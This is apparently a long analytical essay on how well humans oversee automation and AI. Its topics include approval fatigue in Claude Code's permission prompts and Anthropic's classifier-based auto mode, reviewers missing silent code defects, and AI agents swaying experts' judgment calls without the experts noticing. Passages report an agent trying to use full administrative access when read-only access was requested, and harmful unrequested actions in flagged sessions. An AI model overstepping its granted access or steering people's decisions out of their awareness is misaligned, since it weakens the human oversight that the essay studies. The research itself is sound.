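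*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at telling targets from non-targets, but they needed more evidence before saying that a target was there. This threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

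Demanding more evidence for a rare event is often sensible. Suppose a reviewer notices a type of odd phrase that appears 20 times as often in faulty reports as in sound ones. The phrase makes a fault about 95% likely if half of all reports are faulty, 17% likely if one in 100 is, and 2% likely if one in 1,000 is. In the last case, a reviewer who lets the phrase pass will be right 98% of the time. Letting it pass is still a mistake if the harm from missing a fault is more than about 50 times the burden of following up the phrase. Evans and colleagues make the same point about screening, where a habit that works well in ordinary life may let cancers through.

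A recent experiment suggests a larger role for mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 online participants search for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

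That result is less secure than the paper's title suggests. Each of the 27 people in the low-prevalence group saw 142 targets but could report their thoughts for only about 35 of them. On one of the two measures of fit, a model in which rarity had no effect, even on mind wandering, explained misses about ten times better than one in which rarity led to misses by increasing mind wandering. So there is good evidence that people miss targets when their minds wander, but weaker evidence that rare targets make their minds wander.

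The remedy depends on the answer. A reviewer who saw the odd phrase and judged it harmless might do better with a different idea of how common errors are, while one whose mind had wandered needs a break or more varied work. Motivation appears to help somewhat, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found a smaller effect in motivated people. But its influence is limited. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity influenced people's searches more than reward did when the two conflicted.

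Rare errors also make it hard to notice that a machine has got worse. Tan and colleagues describe automation that degrades silently, so operators have to infer the change from a few scattered mistakes while they work. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer of 200 items a day should find about four errors in a month. If the rate doubles, the expected number is eight, but even a reviewer who catches every error will still find four or fewer in about one month in ten.

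### Supervising a partly automated car

Most of these experiments last a few hours at most, whereas oversight jobs go on for months. Partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road, give some idea of what happens over longer periods. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Drivers whose cars could steer themselves within the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. Once they were used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

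Only about half of the 20 drivers had the lane-keeping system, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. But the change is in the direction we would expect if people check less as they gain experience with a machine that works.

Carmakers try to prevent this by having the car monitor the driver. Some systems measure the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and some lock out drivers who do not pay attention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can fool the force sensors by placing objects on the wheel.

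### From dials to documents

None of these experiments tested people reading AI-written reports or code, so applying the results to that work takes some judgement. The effect of competing tasks probably applies best, because it requires only a machine with a steady record and an overseer with something else to do. Many people who supervise AI agents hand over work to free up time for other tasks.

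The vigilance decrement applies less well to reviewing documents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signals in vigilance experiments come and go, whereas a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A report also stays in view, and its reader can take a break and reread a paragraph. Someone watching an agent's actions scroll past, with seconds to stop a bad one, is much more like Mackworth's observers.

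The low-prevalence effect is a better guide to reading, because it occurs with material that stays put. It also occurs when people have to act to see what they are checking, as reviewers do when they open files. In *No stone unturned* (2026), which tested this kind of interactive search, participants missed more targets when targets were rare, but rarity had no detectable effect on how long they searched, how fast they moved or how much they uncovered. If reviewers behave the same way, a record of their time and clicks will not show that they have started missing errors. That adds to the doubt about how carefully Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the near-perfect AI were reading.

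The size of the effect is harder to estimate for people who review AI output. Most experiments used targets that appeared 2 to 5% of the time, and few went below 1%, where the error rates of many AI systems now fall. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grows as targets get rarer, which suggests a larger effect for reviewers. But they also found a larger shift when people learned after each search whether they had been right. Most reviewers seldom learn that, which suggests a smaller effect.

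Without such feedback, the opposite can happen. In some classification experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, people who saw fewer examples of a category over time stretched it to include doubtful cases. A reviewer of a very good AI might similarly start objecting to harmless wording because there is nothing worse to object to. Experiments on visual search have mostly not found this effect, but deciding whether a paragraph is misleading is perhaps more like classifying than like looking for the letter T.

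Errors can also be harder to see in a document than on a dial, where a failure shows up as a wrong reading. A false statement in a fluent report can look just like the true ones around it. A reviewer may read it with full attention and still miss the error unless they find the source or redo the calculation.

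## What people do when asked to approve AI actions one by one

Some of the best figures on how closely people check an AI in everyday work come from coding agents, which ask programmers for permission many times a day. The companies that run the agents can count the programmers' answers.

### How permission prompts work

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user by default to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. The user could approve, refuse, or approve and tell it not to ask again about commands of that kind. Users could also write "allow-rules", which let certain commands run without a prompt, or start a session in a mode that skipped all prompts.

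Most commands are harmless, and a dangerous one can look much like the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. To catch that at a prompt, the user would have to compare the role in the command with the original request. According to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. A developer who spent 15 seconds on each of 200 prompts would spend 50 minutes a day reading them, so many may stop. The gradual change from reading permission requests to approving them unread is called approval fatigue.

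### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier approval rate of 93% for prompts, so the refusal rate may have more than halved, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of session.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. The figure alone can't show this, since Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for harmless commands, which a careful reader would approve too. The rejected plans don't settle the matter either, because a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, whereas few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. But the 39% does show that these users read and push back when the question is about work they care about.

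In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed practically anything. For example, a rule that permits every Python command permits any program written in Python. About 62% of users had at some point skipped prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

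That is exit on a large scale, but it reveals little about people's motives. Anthropic reports that engineers at the company Gusto were moving towards bypassing the checks because the prompts wore them out. People tired of interruptions would switch off the prompts whether or not the agent programmed better than they did.

### One dangerous command per session

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

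The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance could move the human figure by only about two points either way. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
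| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, 943 commands would have been stopped, compared with 937 by the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check was most needed. This may be because the commands that the classifier missed also looked harmless to the testers.

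Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%, barely above the 3% rate at which ordinary users refuse ordinary prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. This looks like approval fatigue, and it resembles the decline psychologists have found in people on long watches. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

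### How far to trust these numbers

Anthropic had good commercial reasons to want this result. It built the classifier and sells the product, and it published the comparison to explain a decision that also lets its agents work unattended for longer. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode, in which the classifier replaces the prompts, ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging).

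The testers also had little at stake, because the code was not theirs and a deleted database would not have affected them. Economic models of checking predict that people in this position will make little effort, so 13.6% probably understates what developers would catch on a live system, though it is hard to say by how much. Developers with real code at stake still start a quarter of their sessions with no approval prompts, so having something to lose does not make everyone check.

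The commands were artificial too, which probably improved the testers' results. A command swapped in from outside is unrelated to the task and should stand out to anyone who reads it, whereas a real one often arises from the task, as the billing role did, and looks like a reasonable next step. That would make it harder for people to catch, and perhaps for the classifier as well, so 89% may be too high for ordinary use.

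The ranking is more certain than either percentage. Higher stakes would have to improve the average user's performance enormously to close a gap of 75 points, though a careful engineer working on an important system could do far better than average. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the classifier resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

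Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users had their own work at stake. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

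These are shares of flagged sessions, so without the flagging rates they don't show which mode had serious harm more often. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing.

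Because so many users had written allow-rules, some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run without a prompt. The comparison is therefore a poor test of human judgement, but a better test of manual approval as people actually use it, shortcuts included.

### Withdrawing the role

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. If Claude can't make progress after repeated blocks, the program returns to manual approval.

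On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it, and anyone can switch back to the prompts. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change. OpenAI offers something similar in its coding agent, Codex, where a separate reviewer agent can give the final approval, as Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

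This is a documented case of a company withdrawing an oversight role because, it said, a machine does the job better. That claim is about checking commands, not programming. But the company made the decision, so the case shows little about whether people give up oversight because an AI outperforms them. Many users had already stopped checking commands, apparently because it was tedious.

Users can still interrupt Claude, and they decide what to do when the classifier blocks an action and Claude asks for help. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on), Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

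### Judging finished code

Approving commands one by one is an unusually tedious kind of review. People might review a finished piece of work better, because they can test it and think about it as a whole. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began *Looks Fine to Me* by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it properly.

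Some people deliberately checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short or when the AI had been doing well. One called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, one of them when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but didn't make the checks fail. The code had to pass the checks before the programmers could submit it, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

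Participants readily identified the visible defects because the checks failed and the comment explained why. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Programmers who missed defects usually thought they had done well. In 34 of the 43 tasks that had an unfixed silent defect and a confidence rating, the programmer rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high when programmers missed a defect as when they fixed it, so an employer would learn almost nothing about which reviews to trust by asking reviewers how sure they were.

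Laziness explains only part of this. The programmer relied on the automatic checks alone in just six of the 71 cases. In another 23, the programmer did more, but what they did was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but the supplied example might not.

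In 40 cases, the programmers did test something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35, the programmer had the evidence on the screen but did not realise what it meant. The programmers recognised the other 30 defects and fixed 26 of them. In the remaining two of the 71 cases, they fixed the defect by reading and editing the code. So most failures came from not knowing what to test or how to read the result, and greater effort would have prevented only some of them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for the conditions of effective oversight, these programmers often had fitting intentions but lacked epistemic access.

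Participants still spent longer on tasks where they caught the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke counts would therefore be a misleading way for a manager to judge reviewers.

People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but a single correct result from the agent may have been enough to undo the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible defect, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

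The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51% on the next three. Their checks were better targeted, though they were no more likely to check than before. Part of the improvement may have come from practice or from suspicion, since one participant said the results made them think there "might be a trap in the questions".

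Four of the six tasks had a defect, a far higher rate than a reviewer of a good AI would see. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so 39% may be optimistic for ordinary work. But some participants said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered.

Showing people more clearly what the agent did may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised several tasks at once. Of the 12 completed attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, 10 ended with a wrong result. One participant ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, though the cart contained two.

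The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but here too people became more confident without judging meaningfully more accurately. When they missed an error, they were surer that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. With so few people, the size of these effects is uncertain.

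### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the change of default, suggests a more favourable view of people who stop approving each action. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by Claude). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched to overseeing by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

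That may be right, but the figures would look much the same if users were paying less attention. Someone who approves each action can correct Claude by refusing one, but once they turn approval off, they can only interrupt. Interruptions should therefore become more common even if that person is watching less closely than before. The figures are also averages over many users, so they do not show that the people who turn approval off are the ones who interrupt.

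The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study, a person would have needed about five sessions a day, so those who did were not typical users and may have worked differently from the beginning. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

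Users' reasons for interrupting help show whether this is disengagement or better-aimed attention. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common was that Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much (17%). Smaller shares of users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons.

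So experienced users do seem to direct their attention better, but toward getting the work done, where problems are common and stepping in saves them time. The same figures provide no evidence that they watch for rare, destructive commands, and interrupting an agent after it has deleted a file is too late. Among the 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, those with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects, though a modest benefit might not show up in a group that small.

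Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. Anthropic looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve each one, so people may care just as much about difficult work. But step-by-step approval is still least common in the work where errors are hardest for an overseer to see.

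### Officials who rarely overrode a weak algorithm

People can approve nearly everything even when the machine is not particularly good. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that the tool was a questionnaire with 24 questions. It gave each answer up to eight points, with more points for worse job prospects, and added them up.

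A score above 22 put a person in the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. A score above 59 put them in the third, which in practice shut them out of most programmes.

The staff member who conducted the interview could correct the result but had to enter a justification. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) reports the labour ministry's figures for the first half-year. Staff accepted 99.4% of the profiles, and 51.7% of those who used the tool never corrected one. In almost a third of the job centres, nobody corrected any profiles.

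The quality of the tool does not explain this. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues analysed the tool after a court ordered the ministry to disclose how it worked, and concluded that it did not meet basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable. The designers had also misapplied a statistical model from psychology and fitted the formula to assumptions they had already made.

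GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. These studies do not test whether staff would have sorted people better without it. But the tool added up questionnaire answers, while staff met the person face to face, so they had little reason to think it was more likely to be right than they were.

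A high acceptance rate could still mean that staff agreed with most of the results, so it helps to know what they did when they disagreed. In a 2019 survey of one employee at each of 190 job centres, only 18% said they always corrected a profile that seemed wrong, and another 40% said they usually did. A third said they usually or always deferred to the profile and let it stand.

In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska examine why staff who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it, and point to an ambiguous policy, managers' interpretation of the rules, electronic surveillance and poor working conditions. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish tool, adds professional norms and the technology itself, which made accepting the algorithm's output easier than correcting it because a correction required a justification.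 It also argues that earlier research had focused too much on the limits of human thinking.

Staff filled in most of the questionnaire themselves, so those who had roughly worked out the scoring could also change a person's profile by changing an answer. For example, a person with 60 points who had registered mainly to get health insurance belonged in the third profile. If the employee instead recorded that the person mainly wanted help finding work, the score fell to 56 and the person moved to the second profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff did work around the system without openly correcting it, so the 99.4% figure probably overstates how often they let the tool decide.

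## When experts can no longer improve on what they review

A reviewer who reads every output carefully can still make the results worse by changing answers that were right. Careful review helps only when the reviewer knows something the AI got wrong, which happens less often as the AI improves.

### A reviewer's net contribution

Suppose an AI system gets a share a of its outputs right. A reviewer puts right a share c of its errors, but also wrongly overturns a share w of its correct outputs. Review raises the share of correct outputs by (1 − a)c and lowers it by aw, so the reviewer's net contribution is

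(1 − a)c − aw

Take a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors and wrongly overturns 3% of correct outputs:

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs spoiled per 1,000 | Net change in accuracy | c/w needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60 | 24 | +3.6 points | 4 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | +0.3 points | 9 |
| 95% | 15 | 28.5 | −1.35 points | 19 |
| 99% | 3 | 29.7 | −2.67 points | 99 |

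The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Their contribution turns negative because a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. They break even when

c/w = a/(1 − a)

This reviewer's ratio is 10, so they stop improving the results once the AI is about 91% accurate. To improve on a 99% accurate AI while still catching 30% of its errors, they would have to spoil fewer than one in 330 of its correct outputs. A radiologist who is right on 95% of scans, and who overrides a 99% accurate tool whenever they disagree with it, has a ratio of 19 but would need one above 99 to improve on the tool.

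In practice, c and w will change. The errors that remain in a better system are probably harder to spot, which lowers c, but reviewers may also learn to object less often, which lowers w. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a c and a w of zero and contributes nothing. In the bottom two rows, that is better than careful work, so a manager who tracks only the accuracy of the final output would prefer reviewers who have stopped checking.

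### Doctors editing AI answers

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, gave an early sign of this change among experts. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic medical conversations, with about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. One of its own models, GPT-4.1, marked the replies and agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

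According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. Answers that doctors wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, were outscoring the doctors. The o3 model scored 0.60, nearly twice GPT-4o's 0.32 in August 2024.

A model can outscore doctors and still leave them something to fix, because a person who writes worse answers overall may still spot a particular mistake. The test also suits language models. OpenAI accepts that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, and completeness is one of the five qualities it scores. As *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out, a physician with limited time and money has to ration tests and referrals, while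 a language model faces no such limits and can list every textbook test.

That paper also reports a small study in which nine primary care physicians reviewed AI recommendations. The physicians followed evidence-based practice more closely afterwards, with overall adherence at 70.0%, and very few of their edits made things worse. They were also selective, and one rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug without waiting for a confirmatory test. These results are encouraging about how doctors use advice, but they measure what the AI added to the doctors' work, while a reviewer's value depends on what the doctors would have added to the AI's.

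*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring that. Nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, partly by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and the doctors' edits mostly adapted generic answers to local practice and local patients' expectations. So the doctors were adding facts that the AI had never received, and a more capable model would also lack those facts unless someone provided them.

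Experienced overseers don't seem to fully make up for weaknesses in the drafts they review. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, compared a Google system with two groups of clinicians across 60 simulated consultations. The system or the clinician interviewed a patient actor and drafted a diagnosis and plan, which a physician with at least five years' experience then edited and approved. Even after the physicians' edits, the decisions were better when the AI had prepared the case. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the clinicians worked under unfamiliar rules, so the study probably understates their ability.

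### Do people and AI do better together?

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. The standard reference is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the combination did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. It usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better.

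The formula predicts that last result for a reviewer who corrects too few wrong answers for each right one they spoil. But the experiments predate most current systems, and the average loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer experiments show more clearly what happens as the capability gap widens.

People still add a good deal when the gap in ability between them and the AI is small. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got between 30% and 80% of the questions right. In one phase, each human team gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. The mixed teams beat both the humans and the AIs alone. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a correct answer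 that neither the humans nor the AIs had given at first.

Another phase tested delegation. Players decided whether to let an AI teammate buzz in with answers on its own or to mute it, and they adjusted this choice to its recent accuracy and the topic. They had reason to be wary, because 29.4% of the AIs' buzzes were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the players' own. The question writers had deliberately chosen material on which people and AIs have different weaknesses, so these results are close to the best case for teamwork.

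The gain from combining human and AI answers almost disappears when the AI is well ahead. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected answers from more than 420 online participants and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that included specialist knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The AI got 68.9% right, while the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues then used each side's stated confidence to decide whose answer to accept for each question. The best version of this method scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone, but the experiment was far too small to distinguish that from no gain.

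A perfect rule for choosing between the people's answers and the AI's would have raised the score to about 78%, because on 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the AI was wrong. In terms of the formula, the people's answers would have corrected about 29% of the AI's errors, but using them everywhere would have spoiled about 40% of its correct answers. It is hard to know when to ask a person, because the AI's confidence was a weak guide in general and no better than chance on the questions about deception.

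For the questions on which the AI was least sure, Xu and colleagues also tried showing participants its two most likely answers, with reasons. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came on questions the AI had got right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

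All these participants were lay people, and experts might have caught more of the errors on specialist questions. Still, the tournament and this experiment fit the older meta-analysis. The people in the tournament were about as good as their AI teammates and improved on them, whereas the online participants were 19 points behind the AI and barely improved on it.

A fact-checking experiment allows a cleaner comparison because the people and the task stay the same while the AI changes. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to classify statements as true or false with the help of an AI's estimate, x, of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true. Someone who simply follows such an estimate is right with probability x or 1 − x,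 whichever is larger. They measured V(x), the probability that a person who has seen the estimate classifies the statement correctly. Involving a person makes sense only when V(x) is higher than the accuracy of following the AI.

When the AI was confident, people did significantly worse than they would have by following it, but they did better when it was unsure. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases on which it was confident and give people the rest. With GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, this clearly beat leaving everything to the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost no further benefit.

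In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the cases, though a much smaller one than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They ran no new experiment and assumed that people would respond to a given estimate the same way whichever model produced it.

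The experiment also shows why people spoil correct answers. Participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. The AI's help reduced their effort, as Dell'Acqua argued it had for his recruiters, but this made little difference to how much they knew. A bonus for harder work would not have corrected their overconfidence.

### When research makes reviewers surer of a wrong answer

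Reviewers usually see the AI's answer before they start checking it. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs and discount information that conflicts with them. A reviewer who expects the AI to be right may look up three of its claims, find them correct, and approve a report whose fourth claim is false.

Recchia and colleagues tested this for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable AI. They gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned a language model, knowing it was usually but not always right. The model's first answers were right on exactly three of every four questions.

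Afterwards, the participants were right 71% of the time, so the AI had helped them a great deal, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, which makes c 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they were wrong on about 18% of the questions that the model got right. The ratio of these two rates is about 2, and it would need to be 3 for them to match an AI that is 75% accurate.

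Even the 72 successes make the participants look more capable than they were. In 20 of them, the model switched during the conversation to arguing for the correct answer. In 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. This works only when the model contradicts itself, and Recchia and colleagues doubt that it would work on a model that is good at deceiving or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

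Half of the participants had read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began. They deferred less and did better on the questions the model had got wrong. They scored 73% overall, no better than the model. Offering a bonus for good questioning strategies did not significantly change accuracy.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time, paying 106 freelancers to work through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a checklist written by GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers with the checklist were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer without reading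 it. The research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues had picked the subjects because these people were not lawyers or surgeons. Bowman and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in 2022, when people who talked to a language model beat both the model and people working alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data, they found that participants who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right on questions of factual knowledge. This suggests that much of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest.

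Such a strategy works only while people have knowledge that the model lacks. That advantage shrinks as models improve at law and medicine. It should last longer for the kind of knowledge the ophthalmologists added, such as how their own hospital arranges follow-up visits.

Experts have their own form of this bias. In Gor and colleagues' tournament, teams missed only 3.7% of their opportunities to take up a correct AI suggestion, and the AI led them away from a right answer in only 1.5% of cases. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI teammates agreed with it, the team failed to take up a correct suggestion about 60% of the time. The strongest teams were especially prone to this. An expert who asks an AI for a second opinion may therefore become harder to correct when both are wrong. When humans and AIs disagreed, the AIs' confidence scores were close to useless for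 telling who was right.

### Judgement calls with no right answer

Much expert work involves choices for which several answers are defensible, so nobody can count the errors an expert corrects or the outputs they spoil. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied what experts do with an AI agent's advice on such choices. Anthropic summarized the results in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, published on 27 October 2026.

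In one study, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect a policy had, each used Claude Code to analyse data about an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. Each then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. The task contained four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment* along with the final recommendation. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. Another was whether to weight farms equally or by output.

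For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know its preference had been assigned. On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. A rate of 86% is what we would expect if the coin flip had determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts had made the rest independently.

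When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Many analysts probably had no view for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) ("Experts follow the agent without noticing") reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

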